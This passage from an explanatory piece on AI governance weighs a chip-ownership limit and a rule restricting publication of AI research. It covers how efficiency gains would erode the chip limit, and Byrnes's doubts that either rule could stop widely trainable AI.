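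The second rule matters because the first gets weaker as methods improve. An owner who obeyed the limit could have eight H100s, the same as the server in the table. If methods became three times as efficient each year, that owner could repeat Grok 4's training run after nine years. At 60-fold a year, it would be possible after less than two and a half. If many gains depend on scale, however, the chip limit alone would hold back some algorithmic progress. Forethought considered the opposite policy, limiting algorithmic progress without limiting computing power, and treats the influence of scale-dependent improvements as moderate evidence that it would be ineffective.

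Byrnes doubts that either rule would stop the kind of AI he expects. A single gaming card is well under the limit, and he thinks tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train such an AI once the method was known. Knowing where all the large data centres are would help only slightly. As for publication, he finds it hard to imagine a government treating papers about toy models like nuclear secrets. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before the courts struck down the restriction.
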